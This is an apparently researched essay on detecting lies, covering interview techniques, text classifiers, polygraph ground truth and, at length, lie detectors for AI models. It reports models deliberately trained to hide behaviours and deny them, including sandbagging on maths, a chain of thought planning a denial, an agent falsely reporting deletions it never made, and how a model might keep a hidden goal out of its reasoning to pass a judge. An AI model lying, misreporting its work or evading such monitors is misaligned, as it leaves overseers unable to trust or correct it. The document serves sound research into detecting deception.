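In a method called the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer asks for a free account and reveals the evidence late and gradually. Brennen and Magnussen cite two meta-analyses of this method, which found effects of 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations. The second effect is far larger than that of any other method they compare. The second meta-analysis included only 16 results, but several of the studies used police officers as interviewers.

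They consider this the most promising method for human interviewers, partly because a successful interview produces a contradiction that a court can examine, whereas a high score for vagueness would give the court only a statistical tendency. But innocent participants in these experiments also contradicted the evidence, and the mistaken memories in the phone-tracking study show how easily that can happen, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further. The method is also useless to an interviewer who has no independent evidence, such as an officer questioning passengers at an airport.

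### Scoring a statement by hand or by computer

In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which courts in many countries accept, a trained reader examines a statement after the interview for features that should be more common in real memories, such as unexpected complications, admitted gaps in memory and excuses for the culprit's behaviour. Two meta-analyses found differences of 1.01 and 0.74 standard deviations between true and false statements.

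Even the larger figure leaves a great deal of overlap between true and false statements. According to Brennen and Magnussen, a threshold that caught 95 percent of false statements would also flag 75 percent of true ones, while a threshold that flagged only 1 percent of true statements would catch fewer than 9 percent of false ones. Accuracy is usually estimated at about 70 percent, but many studies measured it on the same statements they had used to choose the best way to combine the criteria. By one estimate, this inflates accuracy by 12 percentage points, so the real figure may be 58 percent.

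A computer can score thousands of statements in the time a reader takes to score one. Researchers label statements true or false, convert the words into numbers, and train a program to predict the labels. The numbers may be counts of certain kinds of words or embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a long list of values.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 289 reports on such programs. It pooled results from 3,653 models tested on 97 sets of statements, and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent when half the statements were lies. If a model errs equally often on lies and truths, its verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, much better than an unaided judge's 1.2. But if one hotel review in 20 is fake, a review the model flags has only a 13 percent chance of being fake.

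When most of the statements belonged to one group, the models often did worse than a rule that ignored the text and always chose the larger group. With 90 percent of the statements in one group, the models' predicted accuracy was 83.6 percent, compared with 90 percent for that rule.

Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar material. Models tested on a separate dataset scored up to 4.7 percentage points lower on average than those tested on held-back parts of their original dataset. Some did far worse, and a model that had learned to spot false opinions could drop to chance on false accounts of people's plans. Only 24 percent of all the models were tested on a separate dataset. A liar can also rewrite a statement to mislead a classifier, and few ordinary accuracy tests account for this.

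More advanced programs brought little improvement. Embeddings added 1.5 percentage points over simpler counts of words and other features. When researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, for the task, they did 3.5 points better than traditional statistical models. Large language models did 1.2 points worse than the traditional models, but researchers had mostly asked them for a verdict without training them on labelled lies. The review covers work published up to the end of 2025, and its examples of large language models include GPT-4.5 and Llama 2. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, especially after training.

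Letting people review a computer program's verdicts doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In an experiment that Brennen and Magnussen describe, people wrote true or false accounts of what they planned to do the following week, and a program classified 69 percent of them correctly. When people could adjust or overrule the program's verdicts, accuracy fell to chance.

### Is there a ceiling at 70 to 75 percent?

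Loconte and colleagues argue that the accuracy of lie detection from words has reached a ceiling. Their main evidence is that unrelated methods produce similar accuracy figures. Hartwig and Bond's earlier estimate that combined cues would classify about 68 percent of new statements correctly is in the same range. The agreement is less convincing when the lower estimates are included.

| Method | Estimate that supports a ceiling | Less favourable estimate |
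|---|---|---|
| Content analysis by hand | 70% | 58%, without testing on the same statements |
| Mental-load and related interviews | 71% | 60% for human judges, or 55% corrected for publication bias |
| Automated text analysis | 74.4% | Up to about 5 points lower on separate datasets |

If the lower estimates are right, the first two methods are well below the supposed ceiling, and the figures are similar partly because the research has similar flaws.

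Individual results can also be well above the average. The 95 percent confidence interval for the pooled accuracy, 71.2 to 77.4 percent, describes only the uncertainty in the average, and results from different datasets and reports varied far more. Loconte and colleagues measured this variation on a logarithmic scale, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is accuracy. The average of 74.4 percent is 1.07 on that scale. The variance was 0.29 between datasets and 0.55 between reports, so the combined standard deviation is √0.84, or about 0.92. If the results follow a bell curve on this scale, 95 percent of them should lie within 1.07 ± 1.80, or accuracies from about 33 to 95 percent.

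On the same assumption, only about one setting in nine would have an accuracy between 70 and 75 percent. Nearly half would be above that band and about two-fifths below it. The bell curve is only an approximation, and the low end of the full range, which is well below guessing, probably exaggerates how badly models do. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a single limit on accuracy in every setting.

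However, the high scores may not reflect better lie detection. About a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A program could do well by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying. Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers decide which statements count as lies. The differences in method that Loconte and colleagues recorded, together with the balance of lies and truths, explained only 30 percent of the variation. Much of the rest came from unexplained differences between datasets.

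Accuracy must have some limit for any given set of statements, because a program can't recover information that the words don't contain. The limit will be different for a one-line review and an hour's interview, and an interviewer can raise it by asking a better question. The literature review shows modest average accuracy across 25 years of work on mostly similar data, but it doesn't establish how much information about lying those statements contain.

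## Testing whether an AI system is lying

A tester can score an AI model's answers with the same kind of program used to classify people's statements, but can measure much more with a model. When an interviewer questions a person, each question reveals what the interviewer is interested in and can't be taken back. A language model's only record of a conversation is usually the text itself, so the tester can restore the text to the point just after a suspicious answer, ask a follow-up question, note the reply, delete both and try a different question. Fifty questions asked this way can't influence one another. The tester can also change one word of the conversation and rerun it with everything else unchanged.

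Some testers can look inside the model too. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use to predict the next token. A tester who runs the model on their own computers can record these numbers exactly, but nobody knows in advance which of them, if any, differ between lies and honest answers. People who test a company's chatbot over the internet usually see only its text. Researchers use the term "black-box" for tests that need only the text and "white-box" for tests that use activations.

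Known lies are also easy to produce, because researchers can instruct a model to lie. To exclude honest mistakes, they usually count a false answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly when nothing in the conversation encourages lying.

### Four detectors

One detector asks questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, wrote 48 yes-or-no questions of three kinds. Some were about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some had no right answer, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. After each suspect statement, they asked every question from the same starting point and fed the 48 answers into a formula:

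P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

Here xᵢ is 1 if the model answered yes to question i and 0 if it answered no. The program learned the constant b and the weights w from lies and honest answers by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The sum in the exponent is the logarithm of the odds of a lie. Ben calculated the same quantity by adding the logarithms of his likelihood ratios, but this program fits all the weights together, so it can allow for questions that overlap.

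An answer can be useful evidence without being decisive. On one set of questions, a lying model said that its previous statement was accurate 73 percent of the time, and an honest model did so 95 percent of the time. A "no" was therefore 5.4 times as likely to come from a lying model as from an honest one (a likelihood ratio of 0.27/0.05). The direct question "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5 never admitted lying.

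The detector had an AUROC above 0.99 on lies about new topics. It fell to 0.76 when GPT-3.5 played roles that gave it a reason to lie, such as a pet-shop assistant selling a dog breed prone to illness. When the user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its answers raised this to 0.74.

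Pacchiardi and colleagues also found evidence that their detector measures a model's inclination to keep lying more than whether its last statement was a lie. The detector could flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet said anything false. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It could therefore miss a model that lies once and then answers everything else truthfully.

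A second detector, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025, is a probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The researchers present a factual statement to the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The statement is the same both times, so any difference in its activations must come from the instruction. The probe learns a weight for each activation in one layer and scores a token by

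score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where the h's are the token's activations. One simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations under the honest instruction from those under the deceptive one. The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens. To set the threshold, the tester runs the model on ordinary requests and finds the score that only 1 percent of its answers exceed.

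The other two detectors come from Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They adapted one from earlier work and developed a new version of the other, a "did you lie?" probe. To train this probe, they ask a model which country a famous city is in, after instructing it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. Then they ask, "Did you lie in the last message?" and train the probe on the model's activations at the word "yes" or "no". An honest model and one that stands by its lie both say "no", so the probe has to distinguish them by something other than the answer.

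The researchers discarded cases in which an honest model confessed to lying. Such false confessions can be common enough that a tester who believed them would raise many false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model used in many experiments, falsely confessed to hidden behaviours, such as fabricating citations, in answer to 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each one. Two newer Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so at most once in 40 questions.

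The last detector is a second AI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, acting as a judge. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The judge reads the conversation, including this reasoning, and rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie. The researchers removed the opening instructions from the transcript so that the judge couldn't see an order to lie. The reasoning can make a lie easy to detect. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing it, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

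### Prompted lies and trained lies

The institute's June 2026 study first compared the four detectors on lies prompted by instructions. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that each model could answer and paired them with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. The tests covered 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

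All four detectors were more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the model's score on a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. This is encouraging, because more capable models might have been better at hiding their lies. For the judge, however, the correlation probably arose partly because some models gave it no reasoning to read. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 or higher on most models but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models from Google, which don't normally write out a chain of thought before answering.

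The researchers next trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each to hide one of seven kinds of behaviour. Researchers call models with deliberate flaws "model organisms". One kind assumed that the user was a woman but denied doing so, one invented academic citations, and one deliberately did badly at maths questions in English but not in other languages. The researchers asked each model directly about its hidden behaviour and also asked control questions, such as whether it knew the user's age, which it could truthfully deny. They kept only answers in which the model's chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

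The table gives median results. For the judge, the figures for prompted lies are those of the two original Qwen models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe trained on contrasting prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
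| Judge reading the chain of thought | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 | not given | not given |

The judge leads partly because the researchers kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed. This favored a detector that reads the chain of thought, an advantage it wouldn't have with a model that reasons less openly.

The probe trained on contrasting prompts separates lies from honest answers better than its balanced accuracy of 0.52 suggests. If its scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. With a threshold that flags only 1 percent of honest answers, it would catch about 8 percent of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. That is close to the measured 0.52, so a strict threshold may account for most of the gap between the two probes, which have the same AUROC. A better threshold would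 improve the unrelated-questions test less, since its AUROC of 0.62 allows a balanced accuracy of only about 0.59.

A detector might fail on these models because training affects activations differently from a prompt, or because it can't detect this kind of lie. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model written instructions to assume the user's gender and deny it. The probe trained on contrasting prompts still scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, so apparently neither method can detect this kind of lie, whether it comes from training or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its weaker result on the trained models is probably due to the training.

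### The correction of an earlier result

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe trained on contrasting prompts and corrected an apparent error in its published code, it caught 73.2 percent of lies in a role-playing test. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96 percent while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying the error.

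The error was in how the code set the threshold. The published method averages the token scores in each ordinary answer and sets the threshold so that 1 percent of these averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and set the threshold so that 1 percent of tokens exceeded it. Pooling gives a 200-token answer 20 times the weight of a 10-token answer, so a few short answers with high scores hardly affect the threshold. Correcting the error reduced the share of lies caught, so it must have raised the threshold, which means the original threshold flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary answers.

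The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it raises the share of lies the probe misses from about 4 percent to about 27 percent when few false alarms are allowed.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

A detector for practical use has to catch lies unlike those in its training data. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers test this on 72,863 lies and honest answers. These are divided into seven datasets and come from four models whose activations researchers can record. In some datasets, the model follows an instruction to deceive. In others, it denies knowing the answer to a question about something hazardous, or hides what its developers trained it to do.

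*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on contrasting instructions perform near chance on most of these datasets at the usual 1 percent threshold. On false denials of knowledge by Llama 3.3 70B, one such probe had an AUROC of 0.12, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would give a good test for that dataset, but a tester who doesn't already know which answers are lies can't tell when to reverse it. A judge model did best overall but also failed on these denials. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes that detectors often fail when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

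*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) measured how much worse lie detectors perform on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. The detectors were small neural networks trained on instructed lies from Liars' Bench. With 3,000 transcripts and activations from several layers, their average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on other types. Training on more transcripts made the networks slightly worse at detecting the other types. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a network with more data learns more about the particular kind of lie it trains on, including traces of the instruction to lie.

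The study's main question was how much access outside auditors need, a point that companies and auditors dispute because access can expose trade secrets. Giving the network a single layer of activations, the one closest to the output, raised its AUROC on instructed lies by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Access to activations helped more than additional data did, since 100 transcripts with that one layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without activations. An auditor could therefore ask for one layer and lose little, at least for instructed lies. The finding is less useful for the types of lie that worry auditors most, because access to activations made detection slightly worse when models chose a wrong answer to avoid helping with something harmful.

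Unprompted lies are also harder to detect than instructed ones. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B when the test mixed the two kinds. For unprompted lies alone, the AUROC was 0.72 or 0.53, depending on whether the training examples came from the model itself. In use, the detector flagged only 2 percent of the unprompted lies, and 9 percent of those from a smaller Llama model. The paper doesn't present this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. But subtle, unprompted lies are the ones a tester is least likely to notice without a detector, and the overall AUROC of 0.98 is misleading about how well the detector catches them.

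### What a probe may be measuring instead

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training examples, and honesty may not be the only difference. In one experiment with Mistral-7B, a small language model, a probe trained on facts and lies also flagged science-fiction stories that a user had asked for. It flagged correct code and correct answers to simple reasoning problems too, and it reacted to the word "no". The probe may have been detecting any text that the model was not recalling as fact. Adding stories to the training data as examples of honesty stopped the false alarms about fiction, but not those about reasoning.

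Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the model has to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that tracks obedience to instructions instead of truth will misclassify both answers. Another test made the false answer the more probable continuation of the text, and the third gave the model a character who privately held a false belief. Each of the eight published probes they examined failed at least one test.

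Von Klinski and colleagues also had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false claims, especially when the true answers appeared under the same role-playing instructions. Whether this is a failure depends on what counts as a lie. An actor who says the earth is flat is not lying, and a user who asked for the role is not deceived. The researchers count these claims as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and because a false claim can harm a user whatever the reason for it. The three tests are stronger evidence against the probes because they don't depend on how lying is defined. The team's new probe, trained on elementary facts including true answers that break an instruction, passed all three. This suggests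 that better training data can remove at least the confusions researchers know about.

Confusion about wording is especially hard to rule out when a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. The resulting direction is a set of weights like a probe's, but finding it requires no labelled lies. On Llama, the best version had an average AUROC of 0.916 across types of lie, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one type and tested on the others. It also did better than such probes on two of the other three models, but worse on Qwen.

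The researchers then looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama did know the answer in 78 cases and didn't in 112. Directions based on characters had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but the best 2.5 percent of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733. The character directions had mostly been responding to the words of a denial. The random directions probably did so well because the two groups of replies answered different questions, so their activations differed for reasons unrelated to lying.

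A direction based on knowledge did better. The researchers took 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction had an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama's identical replies, above the 0.733 mark. It also beat the random directions it was compared with on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The result is modest, but it is good evidence that activations can carry information about lying that the text doesn't. None of the team's detectors was reliable with a strict threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset, none caught more than 47 percent of lies on average for any model.

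### Aletheia's Quest

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) was a public competition with $50,000 in prizes to build the best lie detector for language models. It was held mainly in July 2026, using datasets from nine independent teams. Competitors could enter a black-box track, a white-box track or both. In either track, they could use a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which was weaker than the models being tested.

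EleutherAI, a non-profit research group whose team led for most of the month, published scores for the organisers' standard detectors and its own on two practice sets, Iris and Notus. The scores are AUROCs averaged over three families of models.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Standard judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe trained on contrasting prompts | 0.75 | 0.54 |
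| Probe read after a follow-up question | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The standard judge had nearly solved Iris before the competition began, but every standard detector performed close to chance on Notus. EleutherAI's black-box method improved on the judge by dividing its task into steps. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims, and finally decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It decides twice, with the options in opposite orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. The white-box version also shows the suspect model its own conversation as if it were another model's, asks whether the reply was honest, and measures the probabilities the suspect model gives to "yes" and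 "no".

The judge in this method is largely checking facts rather than detecting lies. This works because models learn from much of the same text, so a fact the judge knows is probably one the suspect model knows too. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B could answer, and followed every question with the same apology and claim not to know. Three judge models still separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted lies better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. After accounting for what the judge knew, the researchers found no significant evidence that its verdicts contained any other information.

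This shortcut is useful for trivia but could fail for the lies that matter most, because a judge has no independent information about a private instruction, the contents of a user's files or a goal that another model acquired in training. The judge would also tend to flag honest mistakes about well-known facts, because showing that a statement is false doesn't show that the speaker knows it, as with the record of Anna's phone.

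On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on both practice leaderboards, with AUROCs of roughly 0.95 and 0.97. The final ranking used ten datasets that competitors had not seen. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner of the white-box track also relied on the suspect model's judgement of its own transcript. Their own detector, which combined the character and knowledge directions, averaged an AUROC of 0.657 on eight of the ten datasets, which would have placed it 16th of 30. The successful entries all involved asking some model a question about the conversation, whereas a simple direction only measures existing activations. In EleutherAI's later tests, each of five linear probes did significantly worse than guessing on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

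### Aiding an audit or certifying a belief

Whether these results are good enough depends on the tester's aim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two. The modest aim is to help people audit a model, alongside other methods. The strong aim is to support a confident claim about the model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95 percent chance that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal.

An imperfect detector can help a lot with the modest aim of deciding which transcripts to read. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a lie, and has time to read 500. Reading 500 at random would turn up about 5 of the lies. Reading the 500 with the highest scores from a detector with an AUROC of 0.75, the median for both probes on the trained models, should turn up about 24. This assumes that the scores of transcripts with and without lies follow bell curves of equal width.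 A score that rises with misbehaviour in general, rather than with lying specifically, would also help.

This kind of screening suits AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email or shopping online, because the auditor can compare a suspicious report with a record of what the agent did. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models such tasks under various pressures. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowance of mailbox queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. Their auditing program classified between 0 and 25 percent of runs as deceptive, depending on the model. It compared the agent's reports with the record and did not assess what the agent believed.

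Zhang and colleagues also tried a probe on these transcripts. It had an AUROC of 0.979 for explicit false reports, but caught only 7 of 37 when its threshold flagged 1 percent of neutral turns. It caught all 37 when the threshold flagged 5 percent. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest run of average length (16 turns) would have about a 15 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the first threshold and 56 percent at the second. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts. It can help an auditor find false reports, but its only evidence of what the agent believed is the transcript.

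The modest aim is closer to what people ultimately want, which is to prevent harmful behaviour. A model might also have a harmful goal without being able to report it, in which case a perfect lie detector would not flag its sincere denial. In favour of the strong aim, Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals to pursue them consistently without being caught. Evidence of what such a model believes could then be more informative than one bad action, which might be a mistake it won't repeat. They conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong aim but that the modest one remains plausible.

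The strong aim is hard to meet because a tester needs to know how often the detector would miss a lie from this particular model. Suppose other evidence puts the chance that a model is hiding a goal at 20 percent. The model denies it, and a detector classifies the denial as honest. If the detector errs equally often on lies and honest denials, the chance falls to about 12 percent with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, like that of the "did you lie?" probe, and to about 5 percent with the judge's 0.82. The 5 percent figure would just about meet the standard.

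But the judge achieved 0.82 on models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding. Suppose a model with a hidden goal has a one in four chance of keeping it out of its chain of thought, in which case the judge would clear its lies as often as it clears honest denials. The judge's chance of clearing a lying model then rises from 18 percent to 34 percent, and a cleared model has about a 9 percent chance of hiding a goal. Having the judge read a thousand more denials from the same model wouldn't help, because a model that keeps its goal out of one chain of thought may well keep it out of all of them.

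## Establishing the truth against which a test is judged

To measure how many lies a test catches, researchers must know from an independent source which statements were lies. They call this knowledge the ground truth, and errors in it lead to errors in the test's measured accuracy. For polygraph tests on real suspects, the ground truth usually comes from a confession.

### Cases verified by confession

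Suppose the police test 100 guilty suspects, and 60 of them fail. Detectives interrogate those 60, and 20 confess. Nobody questions the 40 who passed, so none of them confesses. A researcher who later searches the files for suspects whose guilt is certain finds only the 20 confessors. All 20 failed the test, so its sensitivity appears to be 100 percent, although it is really 60 percent.

The National Research Council gives a less extreme example, in which suspects who pass sometimes confess too. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail and 100 pass. If 30 percent of those who fail confess, and 10 percent of those who pass, the researcher finds 70 confirmed cases. The test caught 60 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 86 percent instead of 67 percent. In general,

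s′ / (1 − s′) = k × s / (1 − s)

where s is the true sensitivity, s′ is the sensitivity among confessors, and k is how many times likelier a guilty suspect is to confess after failing than after passing. In the Council's example k is 3, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 6 to 1. The formula also works backwards. If a field study reports a sensitivity of 90 percent and k was 3, the true figure is 75 percent. But k is hard to estimate, because the field studies the Council reviewed generally didn't report whether suspects had confessed as a result of failing the test.

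The figures for innocent suspects can be biased too. *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) describes police who test suspects one at a time until somebody fails, and then interrogate that person. This procedure can make even a coin toss look perfectly accurate. Suppose 1,200 burglaries each have one guilty and one innocent suspect, and the examiner decides each verdict by coin toss. Of the guilty suspects who fail, a third confess, and innocent suspects never do.

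In 600 cases the guilty suspect is tested first. He fails in 300 of them and confesses in 100 of those 300. In the other 600 the innocent suspect is tested first and passes in 300. The guilty suspect is then tested in those 300 cases, fails in 150 and confesses in 50, which clears the innocent suspect. The researcher ends up with 150 guilty suspects who all failed and 50 innocent suspects who all passed. The coin's mistakes never led to a confession, so they are missing from the sample.

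Having a second examiner score the charts without knowing the facts of the case doesn't solve this problem. The sample still contains only cases that the first examiner got right, and with real charts the second examiner usually reaches the same verdict as the first.

A false confession makes matters worse, because when an innocent person fails the test and then confesses, the researcher counts that person as a liar the test caught. Honts and colleagues, who defend the polygraph, cite an estimate by Honts that 83 percent of innocent people who take the Federal Bureau of Investigation's tests face interrogation. They add that neither police officers nor polygraph examiners can tell true confessions from false ones.

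### How the defenders reply

Defenders of the polygraph have tried to measure this bias. *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002) compared 177 guilty suspects who had confessed with 61 who had not, all from US Army criminal investigations. Evidence such as urine tests or surveillance tapes proved the guilt of the 61. If suspects who confess are easier to detect, their charts should look more deceptive than those of the other group.

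A computer scored the charts, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. The test statistics in the paper imply that the computer caught 135 of the 177 confessors (76 percent) and 47 of the 61 others (77 percent), if inconclusive results count as misses. In the National Research Council's example, the test caught 86 percent of the confessors but only 61 percent of the other guilty suspects. A gap that large would probably have shown up in the Army data.

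This is the defenders' best evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Investigators may have looked harder for other evidence after a suspect failed the test, although the Army's practice of testing suspects while the rest of the investigation continued probably reduced this effect. Guilty suspects who passed and left no evidence appear in neither group. Krapohl and colleagues limit their conclusion to agencies with similar practices, and they found only 16 innocent suspects who met their criteria.

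Two older studies they cite in support are weaker. One found that ten examiners scored verified and unverified charts alike. The other found that suspects who confessed scored about 20 percent more deceptive than unconfirmed suspects, who still failed by a wide margin. But nobody knew whether the unconfirmed suspects were guilty. The researchers classified them by the original examiner's verdict, so a guilty person who had passed would have counted as innocent.

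Christopher Patrick and William Iacono tried to avoid the problem in a 1991 study of Canadian police files. They looked for cases in which the polygraph test had not led to a confession but later investigation had. Some of these confessions came from people who had never taken the test, and cleared the people who had. The test classified only 57 percent of the innocent suspects correctly. The police had mostly kept investigating cases in which the test had not pointed strongly to anyone, so the sample should, if anything, have over-represented innocent people who did well on the test. However, it included only 37 innocent suspects, and Honts found much better accuracy for innocent suspects in a partial replication.

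Part of that disagreement is over what should count as the ground truth. The Canadian police asked one suspect whether he had stolen a diamond ring. He said no and failed the test, then admitted that his brother had stolen it and he had sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted the result as a false positive because he wasn't the thief. Honts objected that the man had intended to deceive the police about the theft. But his answer was true, so he was paltering rather than lying, and a study of lie detection should count the result as an error, even though it would have been useful to a detective.

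Another approach is to test pairs of people who contradict each other. Suppose Daniel says his manager told him to empty the restaurant safe, and the manager denies it. One of them must be lying. In a simple version of the method, the test is right with probability p for each person and its errors are independent. The chance that one of them passes and the other fails is then

p² + (1 − p)²

If 82 percent of such pairs split in this way, p is 0.9, and the researcher has learned the test's accuracy without finding out who lied in any of them. (A p of 0.1 fits equally well, so the researcher has to assume that the test is better than guessing.)

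Honts and colleagues found two field studies that used paired testing. The correlations between verdict and truth were 0.72 and 0.80, compared with a simple mean of 0.71 for field studies, so accuracy was no lower in the studies that didn't rely on confessions. But the errors may not be independent. An examiner who has just failed Daniel knows the manager should pass, and may question him more gently. If examiners always failed one member of each pair and passed the other, a worthless test would appear perfect.

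### Mock crimes and better field studies

In a mock crime, researchers know who took the money because they told that person to take it, but little depends on the result. According to Iacono, a question about a pretend theft hardly bothers an innocent student, while a personal comparison question may be embarrassing. Innocent students therefore react more strongly to the comparison question, which is the pattern the test treats as truthful, and the test looks safer for innocent people in the experiment than it is. Guilty students take the test almost immediately after the theft, whereas a real suspect may have denied the accusation so often that it no longer provokes much reaction.

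Honts and colleagues reply that experiments probably underestimate accuracy, because field studies report higher figures. But they acknowledge that those studies generally used confessions to establish the truth, so their reply relies on the figures the critics dispute.

A better study would combine real stakes with ground truth that doesn't depend on the test. David Lykken suggested that the Federal Bureau of Investigation test suspects as usual but set the results aside, without using them as grounds for interrogation. A panel would later use the other evidence to decide who was guilty. Krapohl and colleagues consider this impractical, because the Bureau is unlikely to ignore one of its tools when it has serious crimes to solve.

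The National Research Council suggested less disruptive designs. Agencies could place trained actors among applicants for sensitive jobs, some of them lying and some not. Examiners could log exactly when each admission came and whether it followed an accusation of lying. Researchers could also compare the charts of spies whom investigators exposed without the polygraph with those of randomly chosen colleagues. In 2003 the Council found no field experiments on the polygraph's accuracy. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), the critics' review of newer studies, concluded that the quality of research had changed little since then.

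### Labels in studies of written statements

Programs that look for lies in text learn from labelled statements, so errors in the labels matter too. Loconte and colleagues graded the labels in all 289 reports they reviewed. Only 36 (12.46 percent) used ground truth that was clear and verifiable, as when people describe an object or video that the researcher can also see.

In another 110 reports, the researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't check what they wrote. Someone told to invent a holiday may describe a real one with a few changes, and people also slip false details into accounts that are supposed to be true. In 75 reports, the researchers inferred which statements were lies. For example, some treated a court's decision as proof of whether testimony was true, and others asked people to judge which statements sounded deceptive.

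Weaker labels raised measured accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. The table compares each kind of weaker label with clear and verifiable labels, after statistical adjustment for other differences between the studies.

| Source of the labels | Change in measured accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Instructions to lie or tell the truth, not checked | +5.7 |
| Plausible indirect evidence, such as court decisions | −5.2 |
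| Unreliable evidence, such as people's impressions | −69.4 |

The last figure is almost certainly an artefact. It implies an accuracy of about 13 percent, which means that reversing the program's verdicts would make it right about 87 percent of the time. Nearly all the studies with these labels used material found online, so the analysis couldn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the material.

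Random errors in the labels lower measured accuracy. If a program has a true accuracy a and a share e of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

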